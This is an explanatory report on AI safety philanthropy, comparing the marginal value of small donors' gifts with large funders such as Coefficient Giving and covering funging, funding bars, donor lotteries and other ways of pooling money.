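# Do small donors have an advantage over large funders in AI safety?

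## Who funds AI safety, and what an advantage would mean

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. The companies that build AI systems pay for part of this work. Nonprofits, university groups and independent researchers do much of the rest, and they depend heavily on philanthropy, most of which comes from a few very large funders. Individuals also give, in amounts from fifty dollars to tens of thousands of dollars a year. They disagree about whether their own choice of recipient can do more good per dollar than the choices of a foundation with professional staff.

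### The money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the biggest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, with about $10 billion more already in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the most useful public tally of who gives what. Manifund, itself a small funder in the field, runs a website where people post projects publicly and anyone can fund them. The table's totals come from the November 1, 2026 edition, and the averages are calculated from those totals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds in which part-time evaluators recommend how to spend the money of a few wealthy funders, chiefly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.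 BlueDot Impact is a training organisation that began making grants at scale only in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Average in 2025 | 2026 so far | Average in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M, 232 grants | $1.8M | $287M, 88 published grants | $3.3M |
| SFF | $34.3M, 88 grants | $390,000 | $63.1M, 115 grants (Main Round) | $549,000 |
| Manifund | $5.9M, 144 projects | $41,000 | $7.05M, about 167 projects | $42,000 |
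| BlueDot Impact | under $10,000, 17 grants | $560 | $9.1M, about 1,250 grants | $7,300 |

These figures are estimates, and some are shaky. Manifund counts projects, which can each receive several grants, so its average grant is smaller than the table suggests. Coefficient's public database leaves out some of its biggest commitments, including $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). The $409 million also includes a second fund that covers catastrophic risk more broadly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the organisation's own totals for technical AI safety, security and field-building as $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion expected in 2026. That forecast has grown since the spring, when Coefficient Giving (2026) said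 in a hiring notice that it expected about $1 billion for AI safety and catastrophic biological risk together.

Coefficient's grants range from $12,000 to $160 million, so its typical grant is probably well below the $1.8 million average. Still, the gaps between the rows are far too large for any of these corrections to close.

Several other institutions also give far more than any individual small donor could. Manifund credits Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises rich donors, with $60 million in 2025, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic with $30 million. The bulletin's 2025 column adds up to about $566 million, roughly 70% of it from Coefficient. The forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's share drops to a little over half. That drop means less than it seems to, because some of the money is counted twice and some of the supposedly separate funders draw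 on the same fortune. For example, Moskovitz joined SFF's 2026 round as a second funder and supplied $29 million of the $63 million, and BlueDot has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient.

Part of that drop also depends on money that has barely begun to be granted. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds about a quarter of OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025 by Manifund's count. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation's chair promised at least $1 billion within the year, to be split among health, jobs, community programmes and AI. Manifund guesses that $250 million will go to AI, but as of November 1 the foundation had not published a list of those grants. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on November 19, 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their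 equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Nobody knows yet how much of that will go to AI safety, or when.

### Who counts as small

In this report, a small donor is an individual without grantmaking staff who gives less than about $100,000 a year. A medium donor gives between about $100,000 and a few million dollars a year. A large funder is an institution with paid grantmakers that gives tens of millions a year or more. A donor giving $100,000 a year could pay for about an eighteenth of Coefficient's average 2025 grant, or for two average Manifund projects with money left over.

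The lines between small and large donors are a convenience, and people in the field draw them elsewhere. Longview opens its private funds to donors giving over $100,000 and its advisory service to those giving at least $1 million a year. Coefficient looks for partners who give more than $250,000 a year. In *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026), Manifund pitches its regranting programme to people who give $50,000 a year or more out of their salaries. (Regranting means giving chosen individuals a budget to make grants on their own judgement.) Someone who gives $60,000 a year out of their salary is therefore in Manifund's target group but gives too little for Longview's private funds.

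There are few medium donors, but they matter to this question because evidence about them is often presented as evidence about small donors. Anton Makiievskyi, for example, put up $1 million for a single open round called grantmaking.ai, which funded 33 projects from 581 applications. He is an individual rather than a foundation, but his position is very different from that of someone with $3,000 to give.

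Pooled funds, in which grantmakers allocate money from many donors, span these sizes. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave about $15 million in 2025 with roughly one full-time employee. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the usual choice for small donors, gave $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

The total given by small donors is hard to estimate because the bulletin counts individuals' money only when it passes through an institution. *Find funding fast*, written by the founders of a public listing of AI safety projects, describes most funding in the field as private and held by a few large funds, and suggests that small grants get the least attention. The table fits that description for the biggest institutions, but BlueDot's 1,250 grants in a year suggest that it is becoming less accurate.

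### The last dollar

Whether a small donor has an advantage over a large funder depends on which of the large funder's dollars we compare the donor's with. Neither the funder's average grant nor its most famous success is the right comparison.

Suppose a foundation makes four grants of $1 million each, which do 20, 10, 6 and 4 units of good per dollar. A small donor then finds a project that would do 7 units per dollar. Funding it would do more good than giving the money to the foundation, even though the foundation's grants average 10. The grant worth 20 already has its money, so the foundation would spend the donation on the next project on its list, which would do 4 units per dollar or a little less.

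A funder's last dollar is the least valuable dollar it expects to spend. The relative value of a small gift, written *m*, is the good done by a dollar of that gift divided by the good done by the large funder's last dollar. In the example, *m* is 7/4, or 1.75. The small donor has an advantage when *m* is above 1, and it makes no difference who spends the money when *m* is exactly 1. *m* can also be negative, because a gift can fund a project that does more harm than good.

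The gap between a funder's best and last grants appears in practice as well as in the arithmetic. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that many of its best grants had been "deeply inframarginal", meaning far above the level at which it would still have said yes. He also wrote that the organisation generally tries to equalise returns at the margin, by moving money between its funds until one more dollar would do as much good in one as in another. A funder that manages this has, in effect, a single marginal return across all its work.

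A foundation with billions in reserve may not spend that last dollar for years. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving also thinks that money is worth more to recipients now than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. The last dollar could buy little if many new donors arrive before it is spent, or more than expected if today's grants produce organisations that can use large sums well. So *m* depends on a forecast, and two reasonable people can put different numbers in the denominator before they have looked at any projects.

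Three more terms do most of the remaining work.

The funding bar is the lowest value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. The clearest example comes from global health, where people measure benefits in standard units. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) republishes a passage in which Dylan Matthews of Coefficient describes a bar of 1,000 for health and economic grants, meaning that each dollar has to produce 1,000 dollars' worth of benefit in Coefficient's own unit of account. He applies this bar to a campaign against the Jones Act, a US law that restricts domestic shipping, and finds that a 1% chance of repeal ten years early would justify spending $1.7 million. A campaign that needed $3 million for the same chance would get no funding, even though it might still do a great deal of good.

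Funders lower their bars when more money arrives. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) reports that Coefficient cut its bar from 2,000 to 1,000 during 2026, and that the charity evaluator GiveWell cut its own, which uses a different benchmark, from 8 to 6. Coefficient's AI grantmakers also use a bar, but there is no agreed unit for a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe, so any estimate of *m* for an AI safety gift to one decimal place is a guess.

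The counterfactual is what would have happened without the gift. If a donor pays $2,000 for a researcher's trip to a conference and her university would otherwise have paid, the gift saves the university $2,000 but pays for no extra research.

Funging (from "fungible") is what happens when a large funder gives less to a recipient because someone else has given. Say Coefficient plans to give a research group $500,000, a small donor gives the group $20,000, and Coefficient cuts its grant to $480,000. The group is no better off, and the small donor has really added $20,000 to Coefficient's reserves. Partial funging is probably more common. If the large funder withdraws a fraction *f* of the gift, and an extra dollar in the recipient's hands does *r* times as much good as the large funder's last dollar, then

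*m* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*.

With complete funging, *m* is 1 however good the recipient is. If the large funder withdraws an amount equal to half of the gift and *r* is 3, *m* is 2. So a donor who has found an excellent organisation still needs to know how the large funder will respond.

### Three questions that get mixed up

Arguments about small donors go wrong most often because people answer different questions. One is whether a small gift does any good at all. Another is whether it does less good than it would have done before the large funders arrived. A third is whether it does more good than the last dollar a large funder gives. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

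In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) shows how, again from global health. Announcing a vast increase in Coefficient's support, he concedes that more funding lowers the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants at the margin, but he also hopes other donors will join in. These positions are consistent because a gift can do less good than it would have done five years ago and still do a lot. The drop matters to somebody choosing between charity and a new kitchen, but much less to somebody who has already set aside $5,000 to give, because every option may have become worse together. If the value of a gift and the value of the last dollar both halve, *m* stays the same.

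It is harder to avoid confusing whether a donation does good with whether it does more good than a large funder's last dollar. A commenter on the Coefficient grantmaker's post named five respected AI safety organisations that he thought could use another $10 million, and asked how that could be true while Coefficient had money waiting. The grantmaker gave four possible reasons, without discussing particular groups. An organisation may want funders other than Coefficient. It may have found new uses for money so recently that nobody has checked them yet. It may be waiting for staff to have time to review it. Or it may be able to spend more money usefully, but not "above our ROI bar on the current margin".

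If the grantmaker's judgement is right, only the last of these counts against the small donor, because a gift there still does good but *m* is below 1. Under the other three, *m* may well be above 1, because the organisation went unfunded for some reason other than a low estimate of the grant's value. All four look the same from outside, as a good organisation with a budget shortfall, so a funding gap alone is weak evidence about *m*, though fundraising appeals constantly cite one. Manifund at least makes the right comparison when it claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000.

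The main positions differ on whether *m* is above 1, and for whom. Some hold that small donors can match a large funder's last dollar, if only by covering grants it would otherwise have made and so freeing its money for others. On this view, small donors should not expect to beat the last dollar, and so should defer to the large funder's judgement. Others want small donors to pool their money, through a shared fund or a lottery whose winner allocates the whole pot, so that choosing carefully is worth someone's time. Still others think small donors can beat the last dollar on their own by giving directly where large funders are slow, uninformed or constrained.

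## The view that small donors can match large funders but should defer to them

By 2021 many supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to help others as much as possible per dollar, had begun to wonder whether billionaires' giving had made their own donations pointless. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, argued that small donations were still worthwhile, and that a small donor could match a large funder while doing almost no research.

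Todd's example was the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, to which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had recently given $11 million. If a small donor adds $1,000, Open Philanthropy may not notice, and the centre gets about as much out of the extra money as out of the last $1,000 of the big grant. Or Open Philanthropy may give the centre $1,000 less next time, which leaves it $1,000 for another project it considers about as good. Probably a bit of both happens. Either way, the gift does roughly as much good as the last $1,000 Open Philanthropy gives away.

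In the formula *m* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*, Todd assumes that *r* is about 1. This makes *m* about 1 for every value of *f*, so the donor does not need to know how the funder will respond.

One commenter doubted that *r* is anywhere near 1. Research groups spend most of their money on salaries, and a group may already have hired everyone its managers can supervise, or everyone worth hiring. The next dollar would then do much less than the last. Todd replied that returns diminish gradually and that an organisation can nearly always find a use for 1% more. His reply seems stronger now, at least for technical research, because computing power can be bought in almost any quantity and Coefficient Giving is encouraging its grantees to budget for more of it. *r* can also be above 1. If the funder stopped at $11 million because it did not want to supply most of the centre's budget, the next dollar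 to the centre may do more good than any of the funder's marginal grants. Todd accepted that such a gift could do slightly better than parity.

In 2016 Carl Shulman, a researcher who also consulted for Open Philanthropy, gave a version of this argument that does not depend on *r*. The donor picks a grant that the large funder is going to make anyway, pays part of it, and emails the funder asking it to pay that much less. That sets *f* to 1, so *m* is 1 too. The donor has in effect given to the funder's reserves, much as Warren Buffett gave his money to the Gates Foundation instead of building his own. Shulman treated this as a minimum that donors can always fall back on if they expect to do worse than the large funder.

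Emailing a large funder is not very practical for somebody with $1,000 to give. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient grantmaker estimates that a new colleague would move more than $30 million in the first year, or about $15,000 per working hour. At that rate, spending four minutes on the donor's email would delay about $1,000 in other grants, as much as the donor's whole gift.

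The funder also has a reason not to be fully open about *f*. If a charity needs a fixed sum and Alice learns that Bob will cover whatever is missing, Alice can use her money for something else. So a large funder in Bob's position that wants small donors to keep giving does better if they do not know its plans.

Small donors' parity with large funders holds by the funder's values, but not necessarily by the donor's. Todd assumed that freed money would stay among projects meant to protect the long-run future. But Coefficient Giving also funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in its annual letter that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". A donor who cares only about AI risk may therefore free some money for farm animal welfare, which Coefficient would consider a fair exchange but the donor might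 not.

### Why defer

Parity with large funders is not by itself a reason to defer to them. If every Coefficient grantee offers an *m* of about 1, a donor can choose among them at random. The case for deference also depends on the claim that a donor who gives to groups outside Coefficient's list will probably do worse.

Part of the case for deferring is that choosing a recipient takes time. If an hour is worth $50, someone who gives $3,000 a year and spends twenty hours choosing a recipient has used $1,000 worth of time. Their choice would have to be a third better than the default to make up for it. Todd made the same point about careers, arguing that those hours could go into earning more and so giving more later.

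The rest of the argument is about knowledge. Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and has seen their results, and its staff have private information about the groups they fund. The Coefficient grantmaker gave the example of the latest grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose part-time evaluators typically spend a month or two on a round. Coefficient was happy to fund many of the recipients too, but the grantmaker knew specific reasons not to fund some of the others, and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have decided differently. If people who spend weeks on the question can miss such reasons, a donor who spends an evening on it probably will too.

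I would not put too much weight on this example, because outsiders cannot check confidential information. The same grantmaker also admitted being unfamiliar with many of the recipients. Coefficient's staff know a great deal about the organisations they have investigated but may know nothing about the others.

A critic who replied to Todd in 2021 argued for deference by asking why a small donor should think a project is a good idea if Open Philanthropy has not funded it, and why they should add more money if it has. Together, these questions seem to leave a small donor nowhere to give. The critic argued that a donor who spots something the foundation's staff have missed should write it up in public and let the foundation pay, because the insight can reach the foundation without the donor's money. The critic allowed exceptions, such as grants too small to be worth a foundation's time.

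The question about unfunded projects rests on the assumption that someone at the foundation has looked at them, or would look if told. That was optimistic in 2021, and it is more so now that Coefficient says it cannot keep up with funding gaps even at groups it already supports. Still, small donors have reason to be cautious, because projects that better-informed funders have passed over tend to be worse than average.

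Small donors can defer to someone other than the largest funder. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, was leaning towards letting someone else allocate his personal donations. He wanted a person who shared his values but thought differently enough to notice opportunities he would miss. But choosing such a person also takes research, and a newcomer is not obviously better at judging grantmakers than at judging grants.

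### What happens to the freed money

The question about funded projects is harder for the parity argument. Todd would answer that a gift to a funded project frees the foundation's money for the next one. The critic thought this depends on how the foundation decides what to spend, and described three ways it might decide.

Todd's argument works as he described it for a foundation with a fixed budget, which spends the same amount every year on the best things it can find. If a small donor pays $1,000 of one grant, the foundation spends the freed $1,000 on the next project that same year.

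A foundation with a fixed bar funds every project above a certain value per dollar and none below it. If a small donor gives $1,000 to a project the foundation would have funded, the foundation saves $1,000. It then keeps the money, because every other project above the bar is already funded. The critic's harshest description of such a gift was that it amounts to a donation to Dustin Moskovitz.

If a foundation is short of staff, it funds every good project its staff have time to investigate. Here, too, the $1,000 stays in the bank, because the foundation has no one to investigate another grant. The critic thought this was the most realistic description of Open Philanthropy, and concluded that giving to something the foundation has never noticed might be worthwhile, but topping up its existing grants would not be.

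| How the foundation decides | What happens to a freed $1,000 | *m* if the foundation withdraws the full amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Pays for the next project that year | 1 |
| Fixed bar | Stays in reserve | 0 |
| Limited by staff time | Waits until someone has time to place it | 0 for now |

To put this into the formula, let *u* be the good done by a freed dollar divided by the good done by the foundation's last dollar. Then

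*m* = *f* × *u* + (1 − *f*) × *r*.

Todd's version sets *u* to 1. If *u* is 0 instead, and the foundation withdraws half of the gift from a group where *r* is 1, *m* falls from 1 to 0.5. Sending Shulman's email then becomes the donor's worst option, because it guarantees that all of the money sits unused in a reserve.

Normally, the least valuable dollar a foundation spends does about as much good as an extra dollar would. With a fixed bar, the least valuable dollar spent might do a great deal of good while an extra dollar would never do any, because the foundation would close with that money unspent. Moskovitz and Tuna intend to give their money away within a few decades, so this cannot be literally right.

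### The bar moves

In his reply to the critic, Todd agreed that the fixed bar was the closest of the three descriptions, but he denied that the bar stays fixed. He argued that donors who have committed to giving away a fortune set their bar by guessing how much good their final dollar will do. When more money turns up, from whatever source, they lower the bar slightly. A freed dollar therefore does get spent, on something slightly worse than the foundation would otherwise have accepted, although Todd conceded that this could take several years.

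He gave the example of a foundation that has $10 billion and plans to give $1 billion a year for ten years. Then a group of small donors appears with $1 billion between them, so the best overall plan is now to spend $1.1 billion a year. The small donors could add $100 million each year to the foundation's giving. They could also give all their money in the first year, in which case the foundation should give only $100 million that year and $1.1 billion in each of the other nine, eventually giving all the money it held back. Recipients get the same total every year either way.

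That works if the foundation does put the money back and a delay of a few years does little harm. Another commenter found the second condition very hard to believe for AI. Waiting makes sense if better opportunities are coming, but the commenter saw no reason to think that aligning AI would become ten times more tractable within a few years, and the time left to work on it might be short. Coefficient Giving now cites shorter expectations about when transformative AI will arrive as a main reason for spending faster.

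Todd also built a toy model of the money available for reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In it, the first $1 billion does 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion does 100 per dollar, and the next $100 billion does 10. The numbers are invented, but they show how the value of a small gift depends on the total.

Suppose large donors have $10 billion. Their first $1 billion does 1,000 units of good per dollar and the other $9 billion does 100, for an average of 190. Small donors then give $1 million between them, which also does 100 units of good per dollar. This matches the large donors' last dollar, so *m* is 1. Comparing it with the large donors' average instead would make small donors look about half as effective.

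Suppose instead that another very rich donor gives a second $10 billion. The first $1 billion funds the remaining opportunities that return 100 to 1, and the other $9 billion returns 10 to 1. The new money does 190 billion units of good, an average of 19 per dollar. That is a tenth of the average for the first $10 billion, but still well worth having. A small gift made afterwards returns 10 to 1, down from 100 to 1.

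The newcomer has therefore cut the value of a small gift by 90%, but *m* is still 1 because the value of the large donors' last dollar has also fallen by 90%.

The 90% figure is mostly an artifact of the model's discrete steps. Todd thought that real returns were smooth and roughly logarithmic, so that doubling the money from $10 billion to $20 billion would halve the value of the next dollar. His evidence from global health suggested an even slower decline. Open Philanthropy thought that GiveWell's marginal grants had been about ten times as good as giving cash to poor households, and expected them to be seven or eight times as good as its giving grew. But Todd thought that returns diminish faster in work on the long-run future, where far fewer projects are ready to fund.

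### The money from AI companies

There is now a second very rich donor. CNBC's *Anthropic IPO live updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The $81 billion it raised belongs to the company, but the co-founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. That pledge is worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at that price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Its 5,300 employees may add a lot more, since the company matches their gifts of equity with shares of its own.

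Little of this money can reach AI safety soon. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders have not said how they will divide their money between causes, and at least one is about to give to a US government savings programme for children. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Share prices can also fall a long way before anyone gives.

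If a tenth of the founders' $112 billion went to AI safety, spread evenly over ten years, it would add about $1.1 billion a year to the roughly $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026, an increase of about 60%. On the smooth version of Todd's curve, the next dollar would then do a bit under 40% less good than it does now. If the share were a hundredth, the next dollar would do about 6% less good. Both shares are guesses, and I do not know of any evidence that would settle which is closer.

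Some of the drop in returns may have happened already. Todd pointed out that in work on the long-run future, the total ever spent matters more than the total in one year, so new money lowers returns only when it exceeds what donors already expected. In March 2026 Berger wrote that the AI boom seemed likely to bring a surge of philanthropy, and by July he said that Coefficient wanted to spend faster in response. A funder that expects $10 billion to arrive should lower its bar beforehand. Anthropic's money may therefore already have lowered returns for a small donor who gives in 2026, even though almost none of it has been spent.

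Funding can also fall unexpectedly. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, greatly increased the money available to the field for a few months before his company collapsed. By then, people had left their jobs to start AI safety projects. Funding returned to roughly its old level, but many more people were applying for it, so grants were harder to get than before the fund existed. A small gift was probably worth more in 2023 than it would have been if Bankman-Fried had never given anything.

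None of this changes *m* unless the new money affects small and large donors differently, which it might. Thousands of Anthropic employees making gifts of $20,000 to people they know would compete with small donors much more directly than with Coefficient. But if tens of billions of dollars arrive and the number of grantmakers barely grows, large funders will miss more good projects, and donors with time to find them will have a better chance of beating the last dollar.

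### Which kind of funder Coefficient is now

Coefficient Giving has budgets, but they are not fixed in the critic's sense. Berger wrote in March 2026 that nearly every fund had a higher budget for the year, but he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically. It then did, with $352 million committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Coefficient could not have done that if it were spending up to a yearly limit.

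The organisation does have a bar, and says it will keep turning down good proposals. In his letter, Berger praises the rule that a funder should pay for whatever clears the cost-effectiveness bar. But in September the organisation wrote that "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact is staff time". Staff time is not completely fixed, since the organisation has shortened its investigations so that each grantmaker can handle more grants. It is less clear how much the organisation is hiring. It said in September that it was hiring aggressively, but Manifund found in mid-October that its careers page listed no open roles.

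So the critic's third description fits best in the short run, and Todd's moving bar fits best over several years. That is somewhat discouraging for a donor who wants to defer by topping up a Coefficient grant. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab. If a small donor gives Redwood $10,000 and Coefficient trims the next renewal to match, its grantmakers save no time, and they have another $10,000 to place on top of the large amount they already have. That $10,000 will probably do as much good as Coefficient's last dollars, because it will be among them, but perhaps not until 2028 or later. If Coefficient doesn't trim the renewal, Redwood gets $10,000 on top of a grant meant to let it expand as fast as it sensibly can, so *r* could easily be below 1.

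Donors can follow Coefficient Giving's judgement without topping up its grants, by funding opportunities that it recommends but does not fully fund itself. Coefficient's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. If this estimate is right, *m* is 2 to 5 for a donor who does no research and follows Coefficient's recommendations.

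The estimate comes from an organisation that was trying to attract donors, and it predates most of the growth in Coefficient's giving this year. The ratio could have gone up if Coefficient has lowered its bar since then. If Coefficient has begun to fund some of those opportunities itself, the best of them are already funded. Access is the bigger problem for a small donor, because someone with $5,000 is far below Coefficient's threshold for partners and mostly sees its published grants, which it has already funded.

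## The view that small donors should pool their money

A donor who wants to do better than deferring has to find something better to fund, and that takes time. Suppose she gives *D* dollars and spends *h* hours choosing a recipient, and each hour is worth *w* dollars. If she skipped the research, she could work those hours, add the *hw* dollars she earned to her gift, and let a large funder's judgement decide where all of it went. Measured in the large funder's last dollars, that would do *D* + *hw* of good, while choosing for herself does *Dm*. She gains by choosing only if

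*D*(*m* − 1) > *hw*.

At twenty hours and $50 an hour, as before, *m* must be above 2 for someone giving $1,000, above 1.1 for someone giving $10,000, and above 1.01 for someone giving $100,000.

A donor can't know *m* before doing the research, so she has to use its expected value. Suppose twenty hours of reading give her a one-in-four chance of finding a project where *m* is 3, and she defers if she finds nothing. Her expected *m* is then 1.5. She spends $1,000 worth of time to gain the equivalent of $500 on a $1,000 gift, or $5,000 on a $10,000 gift.

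The formula assumes that she could otherwise have used the time to earn money to donate. Many people on a salary can't earn more by working twenty extra hours, and if she would have spent those hours watching television, AI safety loses nothing when she reads project proposals instead. In that case, reading them does more good whenever *m* is above 1, and she only has to decide whether she wants to give up her evenings. But the formula can also understate the loss if she is an AI safety researcher, because twenty hours of her work may be worth a lot more than her wage.

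Research can also stay useful for more than one year. If she gives $1,000 a year and relies on the same research for five years, she needs an *m* above 1.2 rather than 2. Still, choosing well does more good when there is more money to give, and it takes roughly the same number of hours, which is the main reason for small donors to pool their money.

### How a donor lottery works

A donor lottery lets someone with $1,000 do research as if she had $100,000. She pays $1,000 into a $100,000 pot and gets a 1% chance of deciding where the whole pot goes. If she wins, she researches the question properly before deciding. If she loses, the winner decides where her money goes, and she does no research.

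On average she still directs $1,000, because 1% of $100,000 is $1,000. But if she would spend 200 hours on the decision after a win, her expected research time is only two hours. Both the expected gain and the expected cost shrink in proportion to her chance of winning, so her own gift drops out of the formula. For a pot of *P* dollars, research pays if

*P*(*m* − 1) > *hw*.

With a $100,000 pot, 20 hours of research is worthwhile only if *m* is above 1.01, and 200 hours only if *m* is above 1.1. These thresholds are the same whether the entrant paid in $100 or $10,000.

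A winner can also do things that a donor with $1,000 can't, such as paying someone's salary for a year or helping to start an organisation, and a charity's staff will answer more of her questions. The lottery helps even if she does no extra research. If each entrant would have spent five hours deciding where to give, and now only the winner does, the others save their time and the money does as much good as before.

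The lottery is a bad deal for a donor whose favourite recipient is small. A group with a budget of $50,000 would much rather have $10,000 for certain than a 10% chance of $100,000, because it probably can't spend the second $50,000 as well as the first $10,000.

Giving What We Can, a nonprofit that asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, ran the most recent lotteries and describes them in *Donor Lottery*. It fixed the size of each pot in advance, and a rich benefactor guaranteed the full amount. If Alice, Bob and Carol gave $20,000, $10,000 and $30,000 towards a $100,000 pot, their chances of winning were 20%, 10% and 30%, and the benefactor had the remaining 40%. The winning number came from a US government agency that publishes random numbers, so anyone could check the draw.

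### From 2016 to the last draw

In 2016 Shulman proposed lotteries as a way for small donors to do more good per dollar than a large funder does with its last dollar. EA Forum's *Donor lotteries* credits him with the first explicit description of the idea. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, ran the first lottery with Shulman through his donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants over time. Eighteen people, including staff of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, contributed $100 to $5,050 each, for a total of $45,650 according to *Donor lottery details*. Timothy Telleen-Lawton won the draw in January 2017 with an 11% chance.

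Shulman and Christiano then asked the Centre for Effective Altruism (2017) to run the lotteries. Its grantmaking project, EA Funds, did so for several years before Giving What We Can took over. The pots ranged from $20,000 to $2 million. They shrank after January 2023, when the benefactor stopped providing the guarantee. Giving What We Can (2023) said the reasons were unrelated to the lottery. When it announced the next winter's draw, Giving What We Can (2024) still called lotteries "one of the most effective ways for smaller donors to give".

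That draw, for $200,000 in January 2025, was the last. In April, Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) announced that the organisation would drop the lottery to focus on its pledge. It had run 16 lotteries since 2018, with $4.7 million in winnings. It offered its software to any successor and had begun talks with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism, but no public successor seems to have appeared.

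The pots that Giving What We Can lists add up to about $7.4 million, but the winnings total $4.7 million, most likely because entrants didn't fill some of the pots and the benefactor won them. One critic thought demand was low because the idea is so hard to explain. A donor who agreed with the arithmetic but didn't enter gave the example of a friend asking where you donated this year. If you reply that you traded $10,000 for a 1% chance of directing $1 million, and lost, the friend may conclude that you gambled your donation away, and still has no idea where to give.

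Small donors can still hold a lottery privately. Ten friends can each set aside $2,000 and draw a name. Or a small donor can bet with a bigger one. Suppose Bob plans to give $500,000 to a large charity. Alice gives her $1,000 to that charity, Bob gives it $1,000 less, and in return there is a 1% chance that Bob will give $100,000 to a recipient of Alice's choice. The organisers of the first lottery ended up using a similar swap because Christiano's fund didn't accept contributions below $5,000. But a private lottery depends on the participants keeping their word.

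### The best size for a donor

Small donors could in principle all enter a lottery for a pot of $1 billion. Shulman thought that would be far too big. He guessed that the best size for a donor was between about $100,000 and $100 million. He meant a donor's whole budget, and was comparing it with the roughly $10 billion that Good Ventures had to give.

Below that range, the cost of research uses up too much of the benefit. Above it, a funder can hire staff to do the research, but a controversy over one grant can damage the rest of its work, and recipients may not want to depend on it for most of their income. Its senior managers also have limited time to approve grants and supervise the people who recommend them.

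Shulman calculated that Open Philanthropy's staff gave away well over $1,000 per hour of work in 2016. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving now gives away about $15,000 an hour. Manifund counts about 70 people working on AI safety there, or roughly $14 million each if they commit $1 billion this year. A donor lottery winner who spends 200 hours on $100,000 gives away $500 an hour, and so spends about thirty times as long on each dollar as the new grantmaker does. That attention is of lower quality, though, since the winner may never have made a grant before.

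Shulman raised two objections to his own argument. If extra hours are so valuable, the large funder could hire more people, or the winner could publish her research and let the foundation pay. He replied that a foundation has to manage and vouch for everyone it hires, while a separate donor takes up none of its managers' time. A separate donor can also live in a different city, know different people and have different values.

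His evidence came partly from a few medium donors who had funded AI safety years before Open Philanthropy did. He conceded that being early does not prove that their dollars did more good than Open Philanthropy's last dollar will, because a foundation that waits will know much more by the time it spends that dollar. So the range, which is very wide, is an informed guess.

If the range is roughly right, both the smallest and the largest donors are at a disadvantage. Someone with $1,000 has no advantage just from being small, and needs a lottery or a pool to get one. Coefficient is far above the range, so some of its money would do more good if dozens of medium-sized funders spent it. Something like this has begun to happen. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that plans four grant rounds a year, was due to give about $20 million in its first round. Manifund lists Moskovitz, Tallinn and the Long-Term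 Future Fund among the new fund's backers.

That also weakens the case for another $100,000 pot. The field had very few medium-sized funders in 2016, but it now has several with paid or part-time grantmakers, who have probably funded some of the opportunities that a lottery winner would have found then.

Shulman advised small donors to aim for $50,000 to $500,000 and then reconsider. Suppose the winner of a $100,000 pot finds a new organisation that needs $300,000, and finds nothing else nearly as good. She could enter a second lottery for a 10% chance of $1 million. But if she won, she would fund the organisation and have $700,000 left for weaker projects. She would probably do more good by giving the organisation the $100,000 instead.

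### Other ways to pool

A lottery selects its decision-maker at random, which is an odd way to fill a job that requires skill. Under the alternatives, someone chooses the decision-maker.

| Method | Who decides | Can a small donor use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Donor lottery | One entrant, at random | Only by private arrangement |
| Standing fund | A few experienced grantmakers | Probably, through the Transformative AI Fund |
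| Regranting | Several chosen people, each with a budget | Yes, through Manifund |
| Trusted person | Someone the donor picks | Yes, for a donor who knows the right person |

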